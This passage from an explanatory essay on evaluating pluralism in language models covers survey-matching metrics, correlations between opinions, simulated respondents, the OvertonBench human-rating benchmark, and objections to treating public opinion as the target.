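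A model that leaves out a bad argument may give better advice, but it may also leave out something many residents believe. One essay shows that at least one person was willing to argue for a view. Finding out how many others share that view requires a representative sample.

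## Surveys of populations and ratings by people who hold the views

Researchers can check a model's answers against a representative survey, which shows how common each view is in a population. They can also show the answers to people who hold those views and ask whether they feel represented. Both methods test pluralism more directly than scoring how varied the text is.

### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

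To test distributional pluralism, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of total variation distance:

divergence = (entropy of the average of the two distributions) − (average of their two entropies)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick either the model or the public, then draws one answer from it. The divergence is the average number of bits of information the answer gives about its source. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. Many researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. The table gives both distances for the imaginary city where opinion on car-free streets splits 50–30–20.

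| Model's answers | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion every time | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Largest and smallest shares swapped | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Even split among the three options | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Same shares as the residents | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, so both penalize confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree". For ordered options, researchers can use the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match.

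### When a model piles its answers onto one option

A model may put most of its probability on one option even when many people choose others. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, call this majority-default collapse. In 56.8% of the 28,763 combinations of survey question and country they used, no option had more than 60% of the public's answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer would leave out at least 40% of the public in those cases.

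The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by dividing each country into groups by characteristics such as age, gender and religion. A model wrote several perspectives for each group, and the researchers averaged the distributions of answers that these perspectives produced. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the survey results.

| Model | Prompt names the country | Prompt asks for several viewpoints | Several perspectives per group |
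|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Asking a model to consider several viewpoints did not improve the match, and for Phi-3.5 and Mistral-7B it made the match clearly worse. More varied text did not help either. When a larger model wrote the perspectives, they varied more according to an embedding score, but the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.268 to 0.279, and from 0.255 to 0.310 on a subset of questions about health and the environment.

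Another way to improve the match is to train the model on survey answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on questions from the Pew Research Center. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Using the single temperature that best fitted the survey data reduced it only to 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the survey results in advance.

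A model can match the answers of a whole population and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall 50–50 split right, although its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. Wu and colleagues checked for such errors using the answers of individual survey respondents, which were available for 79% of their groups. Writing several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average distance from 0.31 to 0.21 for countries and from 0.38 to 0.27 for groups, so the improvement did not come only from errors that cancelled out.

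A good match also doesn't prove that a model has simulated anyone. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models answer surveys as up to 500 different people, then asked the same models directly what share of the population would choose each option. The simulated panels were off by an average of 12.4 percentage points and the direct estimates by 6.3. On one survey, two of the five models tested produced no simulated Americans who had visited an emergency room, though 22% of real respondents had. This fits the earlier evidence that models often describe a distribution better than they sample from it.

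### Why matching each question is not enough

Suppose half of a city's residents support both a car ban and higher parking charges, and the other half oppose both. A model answers each question by a separate flip of a fair coin.

| Car ban | Higher parking charges | Residents | Coin-flipping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 50% | 25% |

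On each question alone, the model's answers match the residents' exactly. But the model gives four equally common pairs of answers, and no resident gives two of them. The total variation distance between the two sets of pairs is 0.5. The model's answers have more entropy than the residents' (2 bits instead of 1), but this extra variety makes them less representative. A value profile should appear as a pattern in which answers go together, and the coin flips have no such pattern.

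*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, uses for comparison a similar method that draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Of the simple statistical methods in the audit, this one matched the distributions best and the correlations between questions worst.

The two-question test requires pairs of answers from the same respondent. If a researcher asks about the ban in one hundred separate calls and about parking in another hundred, nothing links an answer in the first set to one in the second. Any pairing would be arbitrary, and the correlation would be close to zero whatever the model was like. The researcher has to give the model a fixed persona for both questions or ask both in one conversation.

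When a persona answers questions in separate calls to the model, only its description connects the answers, and a short description may leave out much of what makes people differ. In a single conversation, the first answer is in the model's context and may make the second artificially consistent with it.

### Which opinions go together

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce the correlations between answers to the World Values Survey. They had a small model answer as ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, either by naming the group in the prompt or by using versions of the model trained on Reddit posts from each group. They collected 500 answers per question from each version.

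The trained versions matched the answers to individual questions better for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then compared the correlations between answers. For example, if groups that care more about family also tend to care more about authority, a faithful model should show the same tendency. The table shows how closely each of the other patterns correlates with the human pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

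| Source of the answers | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 |
| Model trained on the group's posts | 0.090 |
| Human answers shuffled between groups | about 0 |
| One random half of the human sample compared with the other | 0.999 |

Both methods were clearly far from the human pattern. The trained versions, which did better on individual questions, did slightly worse here. That reversal is weak evidence, because they came slightly closer on a second measure, the typical size of the error in each correlation.

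Because the model answered every question in a separate call, Williams and colleagues had to calculate correlations across the average answers of ten groups and could not test whether the same individual would hold two opinions together. They suggest generating whole questionnaires instead, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys and studied how answers correlated across individuals. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it did among real people. GPT-6.1-Sol had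 the most extreme results, but it was the only model that answered all the questions in one call, which may have made its answers too consistent.

Raising the temperature, asking for mixed views and adding life stories weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each persona less predictable. The researchers could tell because they also asked each persona the same question twice.

| Respondents | Answers that switched sides when repeated |
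|---|---|
| Real people, ten days apart | 8.1% |
| Qwen with existing kinds of persona | 14.9–18.1% |
| Qwen with the researchers' new personas | 7.4% |

Each new persona differs from other members of its party in fixed ways, through its level of interest in politics, its priorities among six values, and the issues on which it departs from the party line. These personas and the best alternative were compared on one survey at nearly human reliability. Qwen's error in the correlations was 1.65 with the new personas and 2.15 with the alternative, while the error between two samples of real people was 1.10.

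The departures from the party line mattered most. Removing the value priorities increased the error for Qwen but reduced it for another model, Gemma, so stating a persona's values did not reliably make its opinions fit together the way people's do. Asking a fixed persona the same questions repeatedly still helps to separate lasting differences between simulated people from random instability, which is one of the rival explanations for varied stances. It does not rule out cue-following, because a persona's stated party is a cue.

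*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) proposes choosing which of these tests a model must pass according to the purpose. A council needs only accurate totals to learn how many residents support the ban. If it wants to know which residents would accept a compromise, it also needs accurate links between their opinions.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Surveys with fixed options are poorly suited to measuring Overton pluralism, which depends on what a single written answer covers. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge that coverage themselves. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses 1,208 US participants who match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of its 60 questions, 15 are about politics and 45 are about other matters of opinion, such as whether children should look after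 their parents in old age.

Each participant took three questions. For each one, the participant:

1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. rated how well the answers of eight models represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
3. voted on at least ten statements by other people.

The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 on average. The unweighted score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. The weighted score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants.

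On gun control, the votes produced six viewpoints. Of the eight models, only o4-mini covered any of them. It covered the view that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by about 5%. Its unweighted score was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score was about 0.66. Even the supporters of stricter laws did not feel well represented by the other seven models.

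The unweighted averages for the eight models ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. The table compares the models' overall average with some reference points.

| Answers | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Hypothetical answers covering one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | 0.524 if it is always the largest |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

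Almost a third of the viewpoints were missing even with pooling, which counts a viewpoint as covered if any model covers it. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical model that satisfied the largest group on each question and nobody else.

The strict cut-off probably makes the scores look worse. An answer that all six groups rated 3.9 would score zero, even though every group felt fairly well represented. The top three models stayed the same when the researchers tried cut-offs from 3.6 to 4. But rankings depended on the topic. On the unweighted score, o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 went from last to first.

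The participants rated models from 2025 or earlier. For newer ones, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models were not consistently better. These estimates are rough, because Gemini's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 from using the average of the same person's ratings of the other models as the prediction.

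The researchers also compared their scores with an earlier study in which people rated the political slant of models' answers. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral (correlation of −0.41). This can happen because a vague centrist answer can seem neutral while representing almost nobody, and an answer that presents several strong views can seem biased to people who dislike one of them.

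But the correlation comes from only seven models. By the standard formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the data fit anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate link in the other direction. One unusual model can also strongly affect so small a sample, and o4-mini was the most pluralistic of the seven and the second most slanted in the earlier study's full ranking. The comparison does show that a neutrality score cannot replace a test of coverage, because the two can differ for the same answers.

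### Agents that answer for different cultures

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a set of agents could preserve the differences between cultures. Each agent was a language model instructed to answer as a typical person from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria or New Zealand. The agents answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey, and the researchers repeated the test with 18 models.

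They calculated two scores. Alignment is how close each agent's answers are to the most common answers in its country. Value diversity is the average distance between two agents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The most common answers in the five countries had a diversity of 44.1. The models' scores ranged from 20.4 to 36.1, so every model portrayed the cultures as more alike than they are.

The diversity of agents' answers was largely uncorrelated with their alignment to their countries' answers (−0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.37). Grok-3's agents stayed fairly close to their countries' answers but differed little from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents had the highest diversity but matched their countries less well. A wide spread of stances on the values survey was therefore a poor guide to how well the agents matched their countries, even though wording could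 not affect the diversity score.

Some of the measured diversity was noise, since chance variation alone gave diversity scores of 7 to 15 points in a check on random sampling. How well agents match their countries and how diverse they are also can't be independent at every level, because agents that matched perfectly would have exactly the human diversity. With 18 models, the data cannot rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

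Letting the agents see one another's answers reduced diversity by 1.3 points on average, while alignment generally rose slightly. Using different models for different countries increased diversity, but even the most diverse of nearly 1.9 million combinations fell short of the human figure.

The human reference uses only the most common answer for each country, which removes all disagreement within the country. An agent could therefore match Brazil perfectly on this measure while representing only the Brazilians who gave the most common answer to each question.

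### Objections to using people as the standard

Surveys limit what people can say. Someone who would support a car ban only if buses improved may have to choose between "yes" and "no". Williams and colleagues add that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and carries Western assumptions about which questions matter. A model could match every answer and still leave out concerns that the survey doesn't cover.

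Open-ended methods reduce this problem. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) lets models answer survey questions in their own words, then has another model match each answer to an option. This keeps the options from influencing the model, but the human answers still come from a fixed list. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' texts with individual human responses without setting categories in advance. OvertonBench also starts from statements in people's own words. These methods allow more kinds of answers, but researchers must then decide which answers express the same view.

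Grouping people by their votes leaves much of that decision to the participants, but the groups depend on who took part. About 60 people answered each OvertonBench question, and some questions produced more than 15 groups. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, for an unweighted score of 0.5. Its weighted score was only 0.07 because those four viewpoints had about four supporters in total. Replacing a few participants could have changed the list of viewpoints and the score.

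The statements that people vote on matter too. For the 45 less political questions, a language model wrote the first eight statements so that early participants would have something to vote on. OvertonBench adapts its grouping method from Polis, a platform for large public consultations. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines how the developer, the organiser and the participants shaped 119 Polis conversations. It cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a different method than by Polis's summary.

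People in OvertonBench approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups are not arbitrary. A researcher could test how much the results depend on the participants by repeating the grouping with different random halves of the sample. Reporting both scores also helps, because a large gap between them means that the result depends on very small or very large groups.

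The most serious objection is that a model that copies a population also copies its mistakes and prejudices. Wu and colleagues point out that attitudes to vaccination vary even when the medical evidence is clear. If a model gave medical advice in proportion to public opinion, some patients would get advice that contradicts the evidence. Overton pluralism is meant to avoid this by including only reasonable views, but OvertonBench counts any view that a group of participants holds. One of its questions asks for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true, and a perfect score would require an answer that satisfied the believers in each theory.

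This objection limits where developers should aim for a match, but the comparison can still be useful. A model can accurately report that 30% of people distrust a vaccine without telling 30% of its users to avoid it. Jo notes that the target distribution can be a normative ideal, such as fairness, instead of the human distribution. A developer may have good reasons for choosing such an ideal but would have to defend it, because matching it would not show that the model represents the public.
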